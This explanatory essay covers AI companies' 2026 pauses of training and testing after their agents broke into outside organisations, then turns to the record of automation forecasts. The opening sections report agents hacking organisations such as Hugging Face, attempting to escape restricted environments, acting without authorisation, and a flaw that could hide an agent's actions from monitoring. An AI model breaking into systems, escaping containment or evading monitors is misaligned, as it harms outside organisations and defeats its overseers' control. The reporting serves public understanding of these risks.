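After its models broke into three organisations, Anthropic first suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, with software that could block an escape attempt.

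| Company | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in November |
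| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Until some time in August | Resumed with stricter rules |
| Anthropic | Riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

The last row is different because no accident prompted it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects such as alignment. It promised to wait 14 days before using any new leading model to help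 build the next one.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same delay is much less substantial as a slowdown of the whole field. If the time horizons of AI agents double every four months and every company stopped all its work for six weeks, horizons on any later date would be about 21% shorter than otherwise. Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model, so the effect on the field is presumably much smaller.

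Outsiders also have trouble checking these pauses. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see pretraining begin. The post still accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic meanwhile released new models on 9 November and began trading on the stock market ten days later. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, had made a related complaint about the summer's pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

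### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The companies have found part of the cause, since they know which weaknesses their agents used and have some idea of how training encouraged the behaviour. It is much less certain that they have fixed it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before training resumed, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. This resembles the Comet's water-tank test more than the changes engineers made after the first crash, because it tests for the actual failure. But in October METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations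 had not verified the repairs.

Much of the loss has fallen on outsiders. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Customers who lose confidence in one AI company can also switch to another, which makes AI more like driverless taxis than airships. One company might fail, as Cruise did, while its competitors grow.

The main difference between AI and the taxis is who could order a halt. California could take away Cruise's permits, but OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August that the field would have to agree on shared safety standards and that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

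Amodei wants a law to slow the leading companies, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States should pause soon and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. They disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to control a superintelligence, and the history of the earlier technologies can't settle that.

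### Waiting for a Chernobyl

Some people in the industry apparently expect governments to act only after something much worse. At a conference in New Delhi, Stuart Russell said the head of one AI company had told him the scenarios were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* goes a little further, saying that only such a disaster would make leaders act. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can check the remark or ask what the executive meant.

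In the past, governments often acted after relatively few casualties. California suspended Cruise after an accident that injured one person, and Britain grounded the Comet after two crashes that killed 56. In both cases an official already had the power to stop the technology. Steamboats killed thousands of people before Congress passed an effective law, because nobody had that power and Congress took decades to create it. Detailed rules for building boilers resulted from the Brockton factory explosion, not the Sultana steamboat explosion, which killed roughly twenty times as many people. By the time of the Brockton explosion, engineers had a much better idea of what such rules should contain.

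Chernobyl partly supports the executive's view. Within five months of the accident, countries had agreed on treaties to warn each other of nuclear accidents and help in an emergency. They did not agree on a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies mostly on countries reviewing one another's reports. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents before any AI disaster on that scale, though a hotline does not make any company's system safer.

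People can also draw the wrong lesson from a large disaster, at least for a while. Soviet officials first blamed Chernobyl mainly on its operators. If a company could blame an AI disaster on a careless customer, governments might regulate customers rather than training methods. If people could not recover from the disaster, they would be unable to regulate anything afterward.

Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell believes the heads of the main companies want to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Events since then support him only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work on their own, and both chief executives kept their jobs. But the pauses were short. UNN (2026) reports in *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* that Amodei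 recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while his own company has adopted 14. Competition seems to limit how long a company will stop by itself. A government that wanted to act as quickly as California did would first have to give somebody the power to halt a training run, and it could do that before an accident.

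## What past failures tell us about forecasts of automation

The pauses of 2026 delayed AI companies by weeks or months, while forecasts of automation have been off by decades. Some forecasters predicted far too early a date for machines to take over human work. Others, more recently, underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

A forecast that machines will replace people in a job can be wrong in several ways. The machine may be unable to do the task (capability), or it may usually do the task well but sometimes fail (reliability). Employers may take much longer than expected to use it (adoption). Or the forecaster may have mistaken one task for the whole job (definition).

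### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually quote this from his book *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, when machines still could not do most human work. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion.

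Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, but in the rest of the passage, which Muehlhauser quotes, he expected people to keep the work in which they had a *comparative advantage*, meaning the work where machines were least superior. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or give four haircuts in an hour, and a person can process five invoices or give two haircuts. The machine is better at both, but each haircut takes the machine away from 25 invoices and the person from only 2.5, so the owner does better to keep the machine on invoices and pay the person to cut hair. This works only while machine time is scarce. If the owner can cheaply buy a second machine, it can cut hair too.

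Simon thought people would mostly keep jobs that involved rough surroundings, unusual problems or dealing with others face to face. That forecast has proved much more accurate than his most quoted sentence, but it faced an easier test than he intended because the machines he expected were never built.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. At a 1961 panel, after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky bet on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait. People remember Simon's forecast partly because it was so wrong, so it is a poor guide to what experts in general believed.

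### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to much of today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "we should stop training radiologists now". According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, he thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that he allowed ten years at most for this to happen, or until 2026.

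American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

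Hinton's main error was to define a radiologist's job too narrowly. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, advise on which scans to order and carry out procedures such as biopsies. According to The Decoder, Hinton later admitted to the New York Times that he had focused too much on image analysis, though he still thought he had the direction right, because AI was making radiologists faster and more accurate.

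Demand also matters. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that reading time. Each patient then takes 20% less time. If an ageing population needs 30% more scans, hospitals need 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 times as many radiologists, even though the AI works as promised.

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. For the advice to be sound, far more had to be true. A student who started training in 2016 would finish in the early 2020s and might work into the 2050s. To advise her against it, Hinton needed to know what radiologists would do for thirty years, not just how well a program would read scans in five. Some students apparently acted on predictions like his. By 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the country's radiology training places, and The Pennsylvania Gazette describes an explosion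 in job advertisements afterwards.

### Driverless cars and Brooks's scorecard

Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" by the following year. When Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in 2025, it had about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat.

This promise was typical. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that executives made around 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true.

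These executives were right about the basic capability. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. The difficulty was making such cars reliable in rare situations. In November 2025 an empty Waymo taxi came down the street where Brooks lives and tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a large load sticking out of the back. Brooks stood in front of the car to stop it, and it tried twice more. He thinks a human driver would have understood the situation and turned around, and he suspects that a remote worker eventually told the car to do so.

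The meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed, from a car that a family could own and send anywhere without human help in 2017 to what is now usually a taxi that works in certain cities. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. One group answers passengers' calls, another gives the cars instructions when their software can't handle a situation, and gig workers do on-site tasks like closing a door that somebody left open. Paying these workers weakens the financial case for removing the driver.

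Adoption is the next obstacle. In January 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five of those cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. If it kept doubling every year instead, it would pass 50 early in 2029, and Brooks would have been right by only a little over a year.

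Brooks deserves credit for publishing dated predictions and checking them, but his scoring favours pessimists. Most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct even if the event happens decades later or never. A forecaster could therefore keep an excellent score for a long time by predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every new technology.

He also judges for himself whether his predictions have failed. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but he did not count his prediction as wrong, because people still help the cars and the cars sometimes choose where to stop. This fairly describes what engineers have and have not achieved, but the help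 matters less to a taxi driver worried about her job, since one remote worker can presumably look after many cars.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Machines could do very little of it | Capability |
| Hinton: AI better than radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Hospitals employ more radiologists | Definition of the job |
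| Executives: self-driving cars | Mostly by 2025 | None of the 18 predictions then due had come true | Reliability, then adoption |

### Forecasts that came too late

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events, including how AI systems would score on standard tests. Some were experts on the subject and others were *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

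| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, because the same advances in language models led to all four results. Multiplying their four probabilities, which gives 1 in 32,000, therefore overstates how surprising the combined result was.

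More recent panels have also underestimated the speed of progress. In late 2025, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, so luck could explain the result, but it is not the most likely explanation.

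The panel's next forecast was little better. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced this test, which puts AI agents into unfamiliar games and leaves them to work out the goal. The best AI scored about 0.5% in spring 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

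Many news reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 62.7%. The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, lets the model keep notes it has chosen to write. The other also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. A forecaster needs to say in advance which figure will count. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but an employer would use whichever setup works best.

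Forecasters overestimate some technologies. The people in the 2022 study expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was at least 32 times too high. Not every group underestimated AI, either. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of these people followed AI closely, and half of the 421 expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

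| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

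### Why the two records do not cancel

Some forecasts are too fast and others too slow, but these errors do not balance out, because Hinton's advice was about jobs and the institute's panels were predicting test scores. An AI can pass a test years before anybody loses a job to it, or without anybody ever losing one.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of passing some test by 2027 and, if it passes, a 10% chance of replacing most people in the related job by 2030. If replacement cannot happen any other way, its probability is 1%. When the AI passes the test, that probability rises tenfold, to 10%. The forecaster was wrong about the test, but she still has good reason to think that most people will keep their jobs. She may even lower her estimate below 10% if the AI passed because the test was easier, or less like the job, than she had believed.

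Brooks thinks people go wrong by confusing the speeds at which a technology develops, spreads and changes the economy. He says a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid demonstration, after which improvements may come every six months or so. Even software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and a technology needs over 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy.

These are rough generalisations from past technologies, and the revenue figures suggest that AI may be spreading faster. The three companies' annualised revenue rose almost fivefold in 2025, and even a group of enthusiasts had expected only about half the final figure. Brooks has been surprised by fast deployment before, when SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years. But revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, not how many people it has replaced or whether they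 got their money's worth.

### Employers that changed their minds

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had paid too much attention to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The assistant continued to handle most of the chats, so Klarna had misjudged only how well it could handle the rest.

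In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed its decision completely, apologised, and said that the jobs had not been redundant. It could have avoided this mistake by counting its calls properly, which did not require much knowledge of AI.

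Nobody has a good count of such reversals. News reports do not show the rate, because 20 reported reversals could be 20% of 100 replacements or 1% of 2,000. In a 2025 Orgvue survey of business leaders, 39% said they had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those said they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. This suggests mistakes are common, but leaders who regret a redundancy may not have reversed it, and Orgvue has an interest in the result because it sells workforce-planning software.

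Surveys about profit are also limited evidence of whether AI works. When McKinsey surveyed companies in mid-2025, 39% of respondents said AI had any effect on their company's operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5% of the profit to it. The question covered every kind of AI, and only 23% were expanding the use of AI agents anywhere in the company. A small effect on profit at this stage could mean that the technology does not work, or that companies have only just begun to use it. Competition can also hide the benefit, because a company that cuts its costs and then its prices may end up with the same profit as before.

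### Studies of jobs that disagree

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford examined American payroll records in 2025. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in Denmark and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on their earnings or hours.

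Both results could be right. If a tenth of the workers in an occupation are under 26, and their employment falls by 13%, total employment falls by only 1.3%. Employers can also stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of their current workers. The two countries also have different labour laws and economies.

It is less clear how much AI contributed to the American fall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but only 7% by late 2025. Some members of its expert panel blamed AI, while others blamed the wider economy. The median expert expected the share to stay about as low until 2040. This is a forecast of fewer openings for beginners, not of companies without human workers.

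### How to put failure into a forecast

A good forecast usually starts with a *reference class*, a group of similar past cases whose outcomes are known. The choice of class can matter more than any later step. The economist James Bessen found that, of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, only lift operator had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. That record is a good starting point for forecasting whether radiology will disappear as an occupation. If the forecast is only that AI will read a certain kind of X-ray, a better class is tasks that researchers have tried to automate, where success is much more common. The census record is also weak evidence about machines that could do every task in every occupation, because no such machine existed between 1950 and 2010.

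It is hard to forecast the near future better than by extending the current trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 study did worse than a simple rule that did this. Their accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes, so even an excellent short-term record does not show whose views on takeover to trust.

An accident count shows how risky a technology is only when it is divided by the amount of use. Stanford's AI Index counted 149 AI incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, an increase of 56%. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users to 300 million, so incidents per million users fell by nearly half, from about 1.5 to 0.8. ChatGPT's users are a crude measure of use, because many of the incidents involved other systems, such as those that make fake images. The counts also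 depend on what people notice and report. Still, AI may be becoming safer per use even when the number of incidents reaches a record and total harm rises.

The right measure of use depends on the question. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents in Austin by October 2025. With about 30 cars, that is nearly one accident for every four cars within a few months. Comparing Tesla with Waymo or with human drivers would also require knowing how many miles the cars drove and how serious the accidents were.

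Many forecasts also leave failure out by design. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. That estimate excludes the time employers need to adopt the machines, as well as wars, bans and accidents that might stop the research, so it was not meant as the date when people stop working. When the survey asked instead when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

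Forecasts sometimes depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes asking people how likely various disasters would be under particular scenarios of AI progress. Those answers are also conditional and need the same adjustment.

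To predict when a job will be automated, forecasters have to add delays to their estimate of when automation would be feasible. If engineers need five years of uninterrupted work to automate a job, and each of those years brings a 30% chance of an accident that stops them for three months, accidents add an average of 4.5 months (5 × 0.3 × 3). A 10% chance that a disaster leads governments to ban the technology for 20 years would add another two years to the average date, but in nine cases out of ten there would be no ban. A forecaster who gives only the most likely date will therefore leave out the ban.

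### One accident under two hypotheses

How much an accident should change a forecast depends on how much more or less likely the accident was if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that by 2030 most large insurers will let AI settle ordinary claims without human supervision, and then one insurer's AI wrongly rejects thousands of claims in a week.

On one hypothesis, such accidents mainly reveal flaws that are hard to fix. If the technology is on course to succeed, the chance of an accident like this in a given year is only 10%. If it is on course to fail, the chance is 40%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of success is

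(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.22, or about 27%.

On the other hypothesis, accidents mainly reflect how much insurers use the technology, and they are already using it a great deal. The chance of an accident is 45% if the technology is on course to succeed and 50% if it is not. The new probability is

(0.6 × 0.45) / (0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.47, or about 57%.

The same accident cuts the forecast by more than half under the first hypothesis but barely changes it under the second. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same news and still disagree about what it means for the technology. They would do better to argue about whether the flaw is fixable and how often accidents happen per claim than about how shocking the accident was.

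For a forecaster who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the accident, the combined probability is (0.06 + 0.27) / (0.22 + 0.47), or about 48%. This is higher than 42%, the simple average of 27% and 57%, because the accident was more likely under the second hypothesis (47% against 22%) and is therefore evidence for it.

A year without such an accident is also evidence. Under the first hypothesis, it raises the forecast from 60% to about 69%. Someone who lowers her forecast after every accident but never raises it after a year without one will end up too pessimistic about any technology that people use for long enough.

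An accident can also make one forecast more likely and another less likely. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they gave employers a reason not to leave such agents unattended, which makes quick replacement of workers a little less likely. They also showed that AI could break into a well-defended company, which makes it more likely that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. A claim that the attack changed someone's forecast therefore needs to specify which forecast.
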